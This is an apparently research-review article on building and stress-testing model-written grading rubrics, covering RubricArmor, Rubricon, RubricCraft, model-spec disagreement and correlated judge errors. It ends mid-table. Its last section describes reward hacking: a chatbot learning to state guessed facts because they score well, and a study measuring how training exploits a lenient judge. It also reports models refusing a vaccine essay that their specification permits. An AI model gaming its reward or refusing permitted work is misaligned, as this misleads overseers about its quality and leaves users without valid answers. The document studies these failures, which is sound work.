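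Using a better model to write the rubrics can matter more than the loop of attacking and repairing them. Rubrics written directly by GLM-5.1 reached 85.4% on JudgeBench, compared with 73.6% for RubricArmor using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Adding the loop to GLM-5.1 gained less than a point there, but it raised the model's accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons from 72.6% to 78.0%. Apparently, a strong model can write the right answer to a factual question into its rubric without help but still misses things on open-ended tasks.

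The two partial versions in the table test which parts of the attack matter. In one, the attacker only described possible defects, much like a model asked to criticise its own rubric. In the other, it wrote answers that met the criteria but didn't try to make them bad. These versions gained 1.6 and 2.7 points over direct writing, while the full system gained 7.0. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attacker must both aim for a defect and write an actual answer that contains it.

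That seems likely, but neither partial version used the checker, so some of the extra gain could come from confirming defects before acting on them. Testing the full attack without the checker would separate the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on 2,000 prompts, using rubrics from each method as the reward. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons (three models on five measures each). Eight of those wins were by less than a point and none was by more than 1.6, so any one of them could be chance. The consistency is more convincing, but the comparisons aren't independent, because four of the five measures are two win rates, each counted with and without a correction for length or style.

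The trained models also had the highest average scores on difficult HealthBench conversations, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria and the loop never used them, so this is evidence that RubricArmor's rubrics taught the models more than how to satisfy a particular set of model-written criteria.

### Rubricon's five drafts and the pass-rate gap

Rubricon begins by having a model write five drafts of a rubric. To choose between them, Tkachenko and colleagues collect five answers to the task from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, and have the judge grade all eight on every criterion. They then calculate the gap for each criterion $c$:

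$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of stronger model's answers} - \text{pass rate of weaker model's answers}$$

In the shoe shop example, suppose all five replies from the stronger model explain how to start a return, but only one of the weaker model's three does. The gap for that criterion is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. If all eight replies have a friendly tone, the gap for tone is 0, so that criterion doesn't distinguish the stronger model's replies from the weaker model's. Rubricon keeps the draft with the largest average gap.

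It then adds criteria in four steps. First, it takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts. Second, it checks the task for stated requirements that the rubric doesn't cover. Third, a model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A checker that sees only the task and this answer lists specific faults, and another model call turns the valid ones into criteria. Fourth, a model writes the best answer it can under the rubric, another checker looks for anything important that is still missing, and its findings become criteria in the same way.

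Finally, Rubricon deletes criteria that seem to reward the wrong thing. It deletes a criterion if its gap is below −0.10, meaning the weaker model's answers meet it noticeably more often, or if a model judges that an evasive answer could easily pass it. Rubricon then repeats the adding and deleting once.

In the main experiments, the stronger model was GPT-5.1, the weaker one was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was GPT-5 mini. The gap between the two models is a cheap substitute for human labels and probably gives the right result for most criteria. But it only measures which model tends to meet a criterion, and meeting the criterion may not make an answer better. For example, a stronger model may write longer answers, so a criterion that rewards length for no good reason could have a large gap.

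Rubricon can also delete a criterion that the rubric needs. Suppose one of the shop's criteria is now "does not promise a return window that the shop doesn't offer". One of the stronger model's five replies wrongly promises 60 days, while the weaker model's three replies all tell the customer to check the website. The stronger model's pass rate minus the weaker model's is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so Rubricon deletes the only criterion that the 60-day reply fails.

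### How much the weak answers add

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubrics on tasks that already had an expert-written rubric. For each task, they ranked eight new answers from different models by each of the two rubrics and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The average correlation over four benchmarks was 0.428 for Rubricon, which they report as a 9% improvement over the 0.393 for the best rival, RRD, which splits broad criteria into narrower ones.

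Both correlations are modest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.428 means that the two rubrics order a random pair of answers the same way about 65% of the time, compared with about 63% for 0.393. The expert rubrics aren't perfect either. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry tasks because of vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. On a separate test against human preferences, Rubricon was 59.8% accurate and its best rival 59.3%, which is no real difference given standard errors of almost 2 points.

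The results after each step of the first round show what the weak answers contributed:

| After this step | Correlation with expert ranking | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Taking criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Checking the task's stated requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Writing weak answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Looking for omissions in good answers | 0.395 | 31.0 |
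| Deleting misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The weak-answer step raised the correlation by 0.026, more than half of the first round's total gain of 0.044. It helped on all four benchmarks, most of all on professional tasks in finance and law, where the correlation rose from 0.417 to 0.471. The other three increases were between 0.011 and 0.023.

The number of criteria alone doesn't explain the gain, because taking criteria from the other drafts added nearly as many and didn't help at all. But repairing the rubric with weak answers may look more useful than it is because it came before the search for omissions. The weak answers had already exposed some of the same gaps, so the search might have helped more if it had gone first.

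Adding criteria does help on its own if the rubric grows enough. Combining all five drafts produced about 103 criteria per task and a correlation of 0.402. Rubricon did slightly better with 32, which makes grading cheaper and leaves a person much less to read.

Rubricon's rubrics also worked better in training. Tkachenko and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on HealthBench conversations, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with RRD's. They used the physicians' rubrics to score each version's answers to 500 new conversations. The Rubricon version scored 0.739 and the RRD version 0.708, and the Rubricon version also scored higher with two other judges. The comparison covers the whole procedure, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from weak answers.

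### What happens when criteria are deleted

Adding criteria to a rubric can lower its agreement with physicians, as happened on one HealthBench task. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has severe throat swelling and is turning pale, and asks whether to use over-the-counter medicine. The draft rubric Rubricon chose had a correlation of 0.613 with the physicians' ranking of the eight answers. Adding four criteria from the other drafts lowered the correlation to 0.420.

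One added criterion required answers not to state with certainty whether the condition was anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 said definitively that it was and lost points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash said that it could be and passed. The physicians preferred Claude's answer. Rubricon deleted this criterion and six others, and the correlation rose to 0.925. With only eight answers, a few changes of rank can change the correlation a lot, but the reason for this improvement is clear.

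The deletions also left some harmful advice unpenalized. The draft had a criterion against advice that could increase the risk, such as encouraging the friend to walk or exercise. Rubricon deleted it because an answer that says almost nothing would pass it. After that, an answer could give all the right advice, add that the friend should walk around until the ambulance arrives, and lose no points.

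Tkachenko and colleagues argue that some of the deleted criteria concern mistakes that future models are unlikely to make, and that no rubric can list every possible mistake. This argument is reasonable when the rubric only has to rank ordinary answers, but deleting criteria is riskier in training, where an unpenalised fault can become common. Deletion is also the last step in each round, so nobody attacks the final version of the rubric.

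### Using passing answers to compare rubrics

Researchers can also use weak answers that pass to measure how good a rubric is. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) uses them to compare two ways of writing rubrics. In one, a model writes the criteria from a single general viewpoint. In the other, it writes separate sets as a user, a subject expert, a teacher, an AI researcher and a linguist, and a program combines them.

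The small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote both kinds of rubric for 400 prompts. For each rubric, GPT-4o wrote an answer that was meant to meet every criterion but otherwise be as poor as possible. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubrics. If an answer written to be bad is still fairly good, the rubric has few gaps to exploit.

Fu and colleagues found that low-quality answers could satisfy the single-viewpoint rubrics, and they conclude that rubrics from several viewpoints are harder to exploit. One of their examples is a request to analyse the strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. The single-viewpoint rubric requires a list of all the companies, while the rubric from several viewpoints requires the answer to admit that the task is impractical and suggest a sensible way to narrow it.

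The example also shows a weakness in the test. As printed, the answer that supposedly passes the single-viewpoint rubric covers only Apple and Amazon, so it doesn't list every company. A judge that passed it would be wrong, and the answer's low quality would then be weak evidence about the rubric. In the procedure Fu and colleagues describe, GPT-4o is told to meet every criterion, but no judge confirms that it did. Requiring full marks from a separate judge, as RubricArmor does, would fix this.

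The combined rubrics are also longer, and more requirements make it harder for a bad answer to pass, whatever viewpoint the requirements come from. Fu and colleagues controlled for this when they measured accuracy on preferences, by having a model write a single-viewpoint rubric five times and combining the results. On one benchmark, accuracy was 43.9% with this control and 51.2% with the five roles. The same control would have been useful in the test of weak answers that pass the rubric.

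A good result on this test doesn't rule out false rejects, either. A rubric with unreasonable requirements could force even a hostile writer to produce a thorough answer, but also fail a short, correct one.

### Should the checker see the rubric?

RubricArmor and Rubricon both hide the rubric from the checker, but they differ in what other information the checker has and in how they confirm an attack.

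| | RubricArmor | Rubricon's weak-answer step |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of weak answer | Seriously fails the task | Vague, shallow or evasive but plausible |
| Who confirms that it passes | A separate judge | The model that wrote it |
| What the checker reads | The task, the answer and a description of one defect | The task and the answer |
| Test of the repair | The answer must lose marks, and a reviewer must approve | The new criterion must survive deletion |

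It makes sense to hide the rubric because the checker's judgment stands in for the intended standard, and a checker that reads the criteria first may start to treat them as the definition of a good answer. The Paris answer meets the only relevant criterion, so a checker with the rubric might conclude that nothing is wrong. PReMISE's checker faced a similar risk because it knew the answer had already passed.

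Showing the checker the rubric could help because the rubric may contain facts the checker doesn't know. This matters little in RubricArmor, because the model that writes the first rubric sees only the task, like the checker. Rubricon's rubric writer sometimes gets more, such as an expert's step-by-step reasoning on the finance and law tasks. The checker never sees this extra information, but the weak-answer step helped most on those tasks, so its absence can't have done too much damage. A practical compromise would be to give the checker the facts, such as the shoe shop's returns policy, without the criteria.

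Without the policy, both systems would have difficulty with the 60-day reply. RubricArmor's attacker could flag the window as wrong, but the checker is instructed to reject any defect it can't establish. Rubricon's checker would probably accept the number in an otherwise friendly and complete reply. Each system can repair only the gaps that a model can detect from the information it has.

Telling the checker which defect to look for makes its job easier. Without a hint, it could miss one wrong figure in the middle of a long answer. But the hint may also persuade the checker that a trivial flaw is serious. The attacker's task is to find a failure, so it has an incentive to exaggerate, and the checker sees only the attacker's argument. To try to prevent this, RubricArmor's instructions require concrete evidence and separate judgments of whether the defect exists and whether it matters.

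Rubricon doesn't show its checker a claimed fault or tell it that the answer is deliberately weak, and the instructions allow it to report no faults. When the checker does name a fault, that is better evidence that an independent reader would care about it than agreement with a claimed fault would be. But a checker that has to search for faults may also report minor ones, and Rubricon doesn't ask it to confirm that any of them is serious enough to make the answer bad.

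Researchers could easily measure how suggestible RubricArmor's checker is by giving it good answers along with descriptions of made-up defects and counting how often it confirms them. They could also have it review each answer before showing it the attacker's description, to see how many defects it finds by itself.

### When one model plays every part

In RubricArmor, the same model writes the first rubric, attacks it, checks the defect, makes the repair and reviews the result, and only the judge is a different model. Rubricon likewise uses one model, GPT-5.1, to generate and refine its rubrics and to supply the stronger answers for the pass-rate gap.

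Like RIFT's simulated experts, these roles all rely on one model's knowledge. Suppose the model wrongly treats two drugs as safe to take together. It won't recommend the combination as a deliberate error when it is the attacker, or flag an answer that recommends it when it is the checker. The rubric then still fails to penalize the combination after all seven rounds, and the lack of successful attacks makes it look sound.

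The same false belief could also make the rubric worse. The attacker might describe a correct warning against the combination as a serious mistake, the checker might agree, and the repairer might add a criterion that penalises such warnings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker's errors can end up in the rubric. The higher accuracy on labelled pairs shows that good repairs outweighed bad ones overall, but a few of the added criteria could still be harmful.

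Rubricon's pass-rate gap adds to the problem. If GPT-5.1 usually makes some mistake and the weaker model doesn't, a criterion against the mistake gets a negative gap and Rubricon deletes it. If both models usually make it, the gap is near 0, and a draft with such criteria is less likely to win. So the procedure tends to lose the criteria that would be most useful for improving on GPT-5.1. Somewhat reassuringly, the rubrics also agreed better with experts about answers from Claude, Gemini and newer GPT models.

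In *Learning to Judge* (2026), models wrote rubrics and then applied them. Each model's scores were consistent with one another but agreed less well with scores from other models and from people. So when the attacker, checker and reviewer are all the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

Yang and colleagues repeated their experiment with five different models, and the rubrics improved with all five. But they changed the model in every role at once, so each version still had one model checking its own work. A simple next test would be to change only the checker. If many of its verdicts differed from the original checker's, the shared blind spots would be large enough to worry about. A different model could still share some of them, which is why Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the finished rubrics.

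### Repairs that fit one odd answer

A repair has to catch a particular bad answer without penalizing good ones. In the Paris example, adding the most obvious criterion, "states that France is in Europe", would replace a false accept with a false reject. The bad answer would fail it, but so would the good answer "Paris", because nobody asked about the continent.

A second possibility is "does not place Paris outside Europe". This is fair to good answers but nearly useless, since hardly any real answer would make that mistake. A broader version, "makes no false statements about Paris or France", would catch many more errors, but the judge would have to know the facts. Roy and colleagues had to keep their repairs to reused rubrics general because each rubric covered many topics. For a single task, the repairer can choose a general or a specific repair, and a specific one is the easiest way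 to make one bad answer lose marks.

RubricArmor's automatic test wouldn't distinguish between these repairs, because it regrades only the bad answer. The reviewer has to notice if the new criterion also rejects good answers. Regrading a few good answers would check this more directly, though someone would first have to decide which answers are good.

Results from partial versions of RubricArmor suggest that repairs can make a rubric less accurate. On the set of difficult chat comparisons, rubrics written directly gave the right result 74.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 69.1% when the repairs were based on descriptions of possible defects and to 70.8% when they were based on answers with no deliberate defect. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on unconfirmed defects can penalise valid answers. The full system reached 78.7%, so confirming the defects, or having real defects to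 confirm, seems to prevent much of this harm.

Tkachenko and colleagues saw a similar problem when they compared answers with an expert's reference answer and added a criterion for each flaw they found. The new criteria tended to demand the expert's particular details or choices, even where other answers were equally good, and Rubricon doesn't use that step. When it works from weak answers, Rubricon instructs the model that writes the criteria to skip any fault that matters only to the answer being examined. The model must also imagine a correct answer that would fail the new criterion and a wrong one that would pass.

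These instructions don't always work. Another HealthBench user asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available in a Nigerian village, or whether to travel or use a traditional remedy. Given a weak answer, Rubricon added a sensible criterion against untrained people buying and injecting lidocaine. It also added one that requires the answer to mention warning signs such as heavy bleeding, high fever and difficulty breathing. The user hadn't mentioned an injury or any symptoms, so a short answer that deals well with the question could lose points.

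Rubricon kept both criteria. It can use the pass-rate gap to remove a criterion that the stronger model's answers fail more often than the weaker model's, but not a criterion that every answer fails. For example, if none of the eight sample answers said that France is in Europe, the criterion requiring it would have a gap of 0 and would stay in the rubric. That criterion wouldn't change how the eight answers rank, because they would all lose the same points. In training, though, it would reward a model for adding the continent whenever someone asks for a capital.

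## RubricCraft: comparing many attempts at the same task

Weak answers that pass a rubric show what it fails to check. To find requirements the rubric shouldn't have, evaluators need good answers that lose marks, which ordinary attempts at a task can supply. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system from October 2026 that collects several attempts at one task and looks for faults in the rubric where the attempts differ, so nobody has to write a deliberately bad answer.

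They explain the idea with an invented task. A user wants a Total column added to a sheet of quarterly sales and the other sheets left unchanged. The rubric has three criteria, and three attempts come in:

| Attempt | Has a Total column | Totals are correct | Leaves other sheets unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up each row with a formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pastes the same totals as fixed numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
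| Uses formulas, but restyles a heading on another sheet | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

No criterion distinguishes the first two attempts, so they get the same grade, even though the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as someone corrects a sales figure. The third attempt's grade depends on whether the judge counts restyling as a change. If the rubric also required the SUM function, the same table would show a false reject, because an attempt that used =B2+C2+D2 would get every total right and still lose marks.

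### How the system tests and repairs a rubric

AI agents play four roles. The solver makes the attempts, ideally with different models and different amounts of reasoning, since we learn little from attempts that are all good or all bad. The grader judges every attempt on every criterion and cites evidence from the workbook. The analyzer looks for faults in the resulting table of verdicts, and the fixer edits the rubric.

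The analyzer applies three tests. For fairness, it re-examines the evidence on criteria that many attempts fail, to decide whether the fault lies in the attempts or the criterion. For coverage, it compares the attempts to find important differences that have no effect on the grade. For conciseness, it looks for criteria that add nothing, such as duplicates or ones that every attempt passes. Criteria that every attempt passes need care, because some, such as "leaves other sheets unchanged", are worth keeping even if no attempt has failed them so far.

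The analyzer also estimates how much each fault changes the score and ranks the faults by that estimate. An unfair criterion worth 3 points out of 10 would normally rank above one worth half a point. The fixer then rewords, adds, merges or deletes criteria while keeping the total number of points the same.

The system accepts a rubric once most attempts pass all three tests and the effect of any remaining fault is below a set limit, which in the experiments was 0.8 on a four-point grade. This limit is loose, since a fault worth 0.7 could lower a perfect workbook from 4 to 3.3, below the researchers' pass mark of 3.5. The loop also ends if a step fails, a repair changes nothing, or the rounds run out. If the rounds run out, the system keeps the version whose fairness and coverage faults have the smallest combined effect.

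### Why the attempts should stay the same

Suppose an attempt scores 2 out of 4, the fixer rewords a criterion, and a fresh attempt scores 3. The new wording may have removed an unfair deduction, or the second attempt may just be better. Regrading the first attempt with the new wording separates the two explanations. Because that attempt hasn't changed, a different grade must come from the rubric or from the judge's inconsistency, which repeated grading can measure.

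The main experiment instead used one attempt per task, by GPT-5.6 Sol, and made a new attempt after every repair. It had no other attempts to compare, so it also couldn't test the idea behind the system. A second version used attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, and regraded the same stored workbooks in each round.

### Results on business spreadsheets

The tasks come from *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of 321 business tasks such as completing a financial model or finding the errors in one. Financial experts made a finished workbook for each task, and two other experts solved the task independently as a check. For all but the chart-making tasks, a program compares an AI model's workbook cell by cell with the experts' finished one. Most tasks came without a written rubric, so RubricCraft wrote one first. It accepted 244 of these rubrics unchanged and 58 after repairs.

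Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the finished rubrics with simpler ones that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from the task and the starting workbook. They used both sets to grade 777 workbooks that the three models made for 259 tasks. "Target cells" are the cells that the task requires a model to change.

| Disagreement with the experts' workbook | Workbooks | Cell-checking program | Simple rubric | RubricCraft |
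|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes work with under 80% of target cells right | 312 | 0% by definition | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Fails work that the program passes | 190 | 0% by definition | 2.6% | 0% |
| Fails work with at least 95% of target cells right | 331 | 42.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |

RubricCraft did better in both directions, so its rubrics weren't just stricter or more lenient. But the comparison was uneven because the model that wrote RubricCraft's rubrics, unlike the one that wrote the simple rubrics, had access to the differences between the experts' workbook and the starting one.

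A further test shows how little the repairs contributed. The researchers graded GPT-6 Astra's workbooks on 242 tasks three times with each of four rubrics:

| Rubric | Wrong workbooks passed | Verdicts that changed between gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 47.3% | 7.4% |
| RubricCraft, before repair | 32.7% | 6.2% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using one attempt | 32.1% | 9.1% |
| RubricCraft, repaired using three models' attempts | 40.6% | 9.5% |

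Nearly all of the improvement came before any repair, and the researchers attribute it to their rubric-writing prompt and the experts' solution. Comparing attempts from three models seems to have made the rubrics worse.

Mistakes in the experts' workbooks may be part of the reason. The three-model version changed the rubric on 20 tasks where the single-attempt version had accepted it. On those tasks, the share of Astra's 19 wrong workbooks that passed rose from 11% to 61%. That is between nine and ten extra passes among the 105 wrong workbooks in the test, enough to explain the whole increase. AI reviewers examined 19 of the 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. They also concluded that the experts' workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. If so, some of the "wrong" workbooks that passed may be right.

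At least one of the harmful repairs, though, made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. AI reviewers might share such mistakes too, so financial experts would need to check the 11 disputed workbooks to determine whether the repairs helped. The 11 are also weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, because the reviewers saw only tasks where the models' attempts had triggered a repair.

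The information shown to the judge mattered about as much as the rubric. The models had saved their workbooks without calculated values, so the judge had to work out the formulas itself. When the workbooks were recalculated before grading, the share of wrong workbooks that passed fell by 16 to 18 percentage points for the three RubricCraft rubrics. No change to the criteria would have corrected the grade of one workbook, which treated a bond's whole final payment of $15,900 as interest and reported a gain of $15,825 instead of $825. The judge gave this workbook full marks when shown only the formulas and 2.7 out of 4 when shown the numbers.

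### Correct work that loses marks

The cell-checking program failed 42.6% of the nearly complete workbooks. Some of those failed workbooks contain real errors, since one wrong cell can spoil a financial model, but others differ from the experts' version only in method.

In one task, the model had to audit a workbook about a company buyout and fix any errors, including typed-in numbers that should be formulas. One cell held the rate 0.053 as a typed number, which the model replaced with a link to a cell that adds 0.018 and 0.035. The value stayed the same but would now update if either part changed. The experts had left the typed number in place, so the grading program counted the link as a mistake and failed the workbook. RubricCraft's rubric allowed equivalent links, and the workbook got full marks.

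This example is less conclusive than it looks. The model got all 21 target cells right, but 46 of the 4,436 other cells differed from the experts' workbook. Hasanbeig and colleagues ran the program with an allowance of 0.2%, or eight cells, so this link alone wouldn't have failed the task, though it would have under the benchmark's own rule, which requires every cell to match. They describe checking only the link's cell, and the other 45 could include real damage.

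Written rubrics can cause the same problem. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, used GPT-4.1-mini to grade calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. One question asked for the sum of an infinite series:

$$\sum_{n=3}^{\infty} \frac{2^{n-1}}{3^{n+3}} = \frac{2^2/3^6}{1-\frac{2}{3}} = \frac{4}{243}$$

A student correctly gave the middle expression as the answer. The rubric offered one point each for the ratio between terms, the first term and the final sum. The judge awarded 1, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively, while the teaching assistant had given all three points.

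The student lost half a point on the first term because the notation around it was confusing, even though the judge agreed that the term was right. The criterion required only the right term, so the judge made a mistake. The student lost the other half-point for not simplifying the fraction or justifying a limit. But the rubric required the limit only from students who used a different method. Its requirement that the final answer "must simplify to" 4/243 could mean that the answer has to equal 4/243 or that the student has to write it that way. Clearer wording could have prevented at least that misunderstanding.

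Yu and colleagues graded each solution a second time with a looser rubric that accepts any valid reasoning, and kept the higher grade. This student got full marks under the looser rubric, and on the quizzes they tested, the higher grade was closer to the teaching assistants' grades than the grade from either rubric alone. Keeping the higher grade reduces false rejects, but a flawed answer now has to pass only one of the two rubrics. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading law exams, recommends giving alternative solutions their own paths through a single rubric. That is harder to exploit, but someone has to know the alternatives in advance.

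### Testing whether a criterion is needed

Researchers can also search for false rejects directly, by writing a good answer that fails a criterion. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) do this before they add any criterion to a rubric. In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps.

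The first test is to take an answer that meets the criterion, edit it until it doesn't, and ask a model which version is better. Here the edit removes both steps and leaves only "29", so the model prefers the original and the criterion looks useful. In the second test, a model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", and an edit then adds a second step. If the longer version is no better, the criterion isn't needed. The system adds a criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both tests.

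Rubrics built with only the first test picked the better of two answers 76.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of answer pairs. Adding the second test raised this to 79.2%. The researchers didn't count false rejects separately, so some of the gain may come from something other than fewer false rejects. The second test works only if the model can think of a good alternative. If it knows just one way to solve a problem, a criterion that demands that way will look necessary. Using attempts from several models would make this less likely.

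### Disagreement about the rules for AI models

Disagreement can point to faults in much longer documents too. AI labs write specifications for how their models should behave and use them in training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions and ambiguities in OpenAI's specification by finding requests that different models handle differently.

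The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had three models write requests that each set two of those values against each other. In one request, a user about to face a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers generated over 410,000 requests and analysed a varied subset of 300,000.

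Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale for each value, from 0 for answers that strongly oppose it to 6 for answers that strongly favour it, and the researchers used the scales to score every answer. They defined disagreement as

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v)$$

where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$ and SD is the standard deviation. If half the models score 6 and half score 3, $D$ is 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

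Three judge models then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the specification, with a majority vote deciding. The researchers drew 1,000 requests from each of three groups:

| | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one doesn't | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
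| None complies | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the last row. If five models give very different answers and none is acceptable, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one of the convincing examples they found, the specification tells models to assume users have good intentions but also to avoid giving out risky information, so on some research questions both helping and refusing break a rule.

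The 4.6-fold increase in how often all five models failed, from 1.1% to 5.1%, is weaker evidence than it seems, because every kind of failure was more common on requests where OpenAI's models disagreed. Among requests where at least one model failed, all five failed about 5% of the time in the random sample (1.1/23.9) and 6% of the time where OpenAI's models disagreed (5.1/82.1). Most of the increase could be because the requests were harder. Still, varied answers should make it less likely that all five fail, so even the small rise from 5% to 6% slightly favours the researchers' explanation.

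The counts also depend heavily on the judges, whose agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42). Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed for 9.7% of requests by majority vote, but for 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Some of those objections reveal ambiguities in the specification. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 accepted an answer that contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it for what it left out. The specification's requirement of factual accuracy can be read either way.

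### Differences without a fault, and faults without a difference

Models can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training data and methods also make models behave differently, and they designed their requests to have no easy answer. In one case, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a weapon from household items, and some also suggested safer forms of self-defence. Zhang and colleagues correctly say that the specification lacks the detail needed to distinguish the better answers from the worse ones, but a document that sets minimum standards may not need that detail.

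Two good wedding speeches might have almost nothing in common, and adding a criterion for every difference between them would make the rubric fail both. Chen and colleagues go further in their survey, arguing that rubric generation has no fixed reference point when a task has many valid answers. This seems too strong, since a rubric can still require a speech to get the couple's names right. But someone has to decide which differences matter to the person who asked, and RubricCraft leaves that decision to a model.

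Agreement among models can also mislead. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present any point of view on request and gives a similar example about a tobacco company. A search for disagreement among the models would miss this conflict, whether the mistake is in the refusal or the rule.

How often two models make the same mistake depends on how often each is wrong and how closely their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which both accept a false claim as

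$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' individual rates of accepting false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average the researchers found within a model family using one method of reading the models' internal activity, the rate is 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, it is still 8.2%. Their measured rates fell by a similarly small amount, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method they rose slightly. Using models from different companies, as RubricCraft does, may therefore help less than one would hope.

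Larger groups of models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so using better models may not solve the problem. The extent of the problem varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all models failed together on about 5% of problems in a mathematics benchmark, but at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions.

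Human labels can reveal errors that models share. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI checked the short rubrics for 596 test prompts based on its specification. The team wrote responses to each prompt, and people labelled them as compliant or not. Whenever a rubric's verdict differed from the label, the team worked out whether the rubric, the grader or the person was wrong. The compliant responses test for false rejects, but only if someone thinks of acceptable responses unusual enough for the rubric to fail them. Stored attempts from several models would be an easy source of such responses.

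## Training a model against medical and science rubrics

In the experiments so far, researchers deliberately looked for disagreements. Training a model to raise its rubric score can find them too, even if nobody intends it to. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the training program makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. A false accept that is rare at first can therefore become the model's usual answer, because the judge gives it a high score.

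Suppose the shoe shop trains its chatbot on its original four criteria. A reply that gives a return window earns 5 points. A reply like "I don't know the return window, but you can check the returns page" earns none of those points. The chatbot will learn to give a number every time, even when it has to guess. It would write false accepts because they score well, whereas PReMISE's attacker wrote them because it was instructed to. This would look like steady progress to the shop unless it graded the replies in some other way.

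Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data for AI models, studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Reward hacking means raising the training score while moving away from what the score should measure. The study is especially useful because it looks for judge errors and rubric errors separately.

### Two training judges and a panel

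The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the average for that prompt.

The researchers ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the judge. One run used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and the other used a strong one, gpt-oss-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the training.

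On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of verdicts in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its mistakes were passing criteria it should have failed, which training can exploit. In science, it wrongly passed a criterion in 19.8% of all verdicts and wrongly failed one in 4.4%.

The panel can also be wrong. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using macro-F1, which combines how well a judge identifies passes and fails (100 is perfect). The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80. The weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So when the strong judge and a panel member disagree, an expert might side with either.

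### How much of the apparent progress was wrong

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the model's answers to 300 test prompts and calculated the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge passes the current answer on that criterion but failed the answer from 25 steps earlier. $J$ is 1 if all three panel members fail the current answer on it. If the judge newly passes three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the first is the only one that all three panel members fail, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%.

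| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
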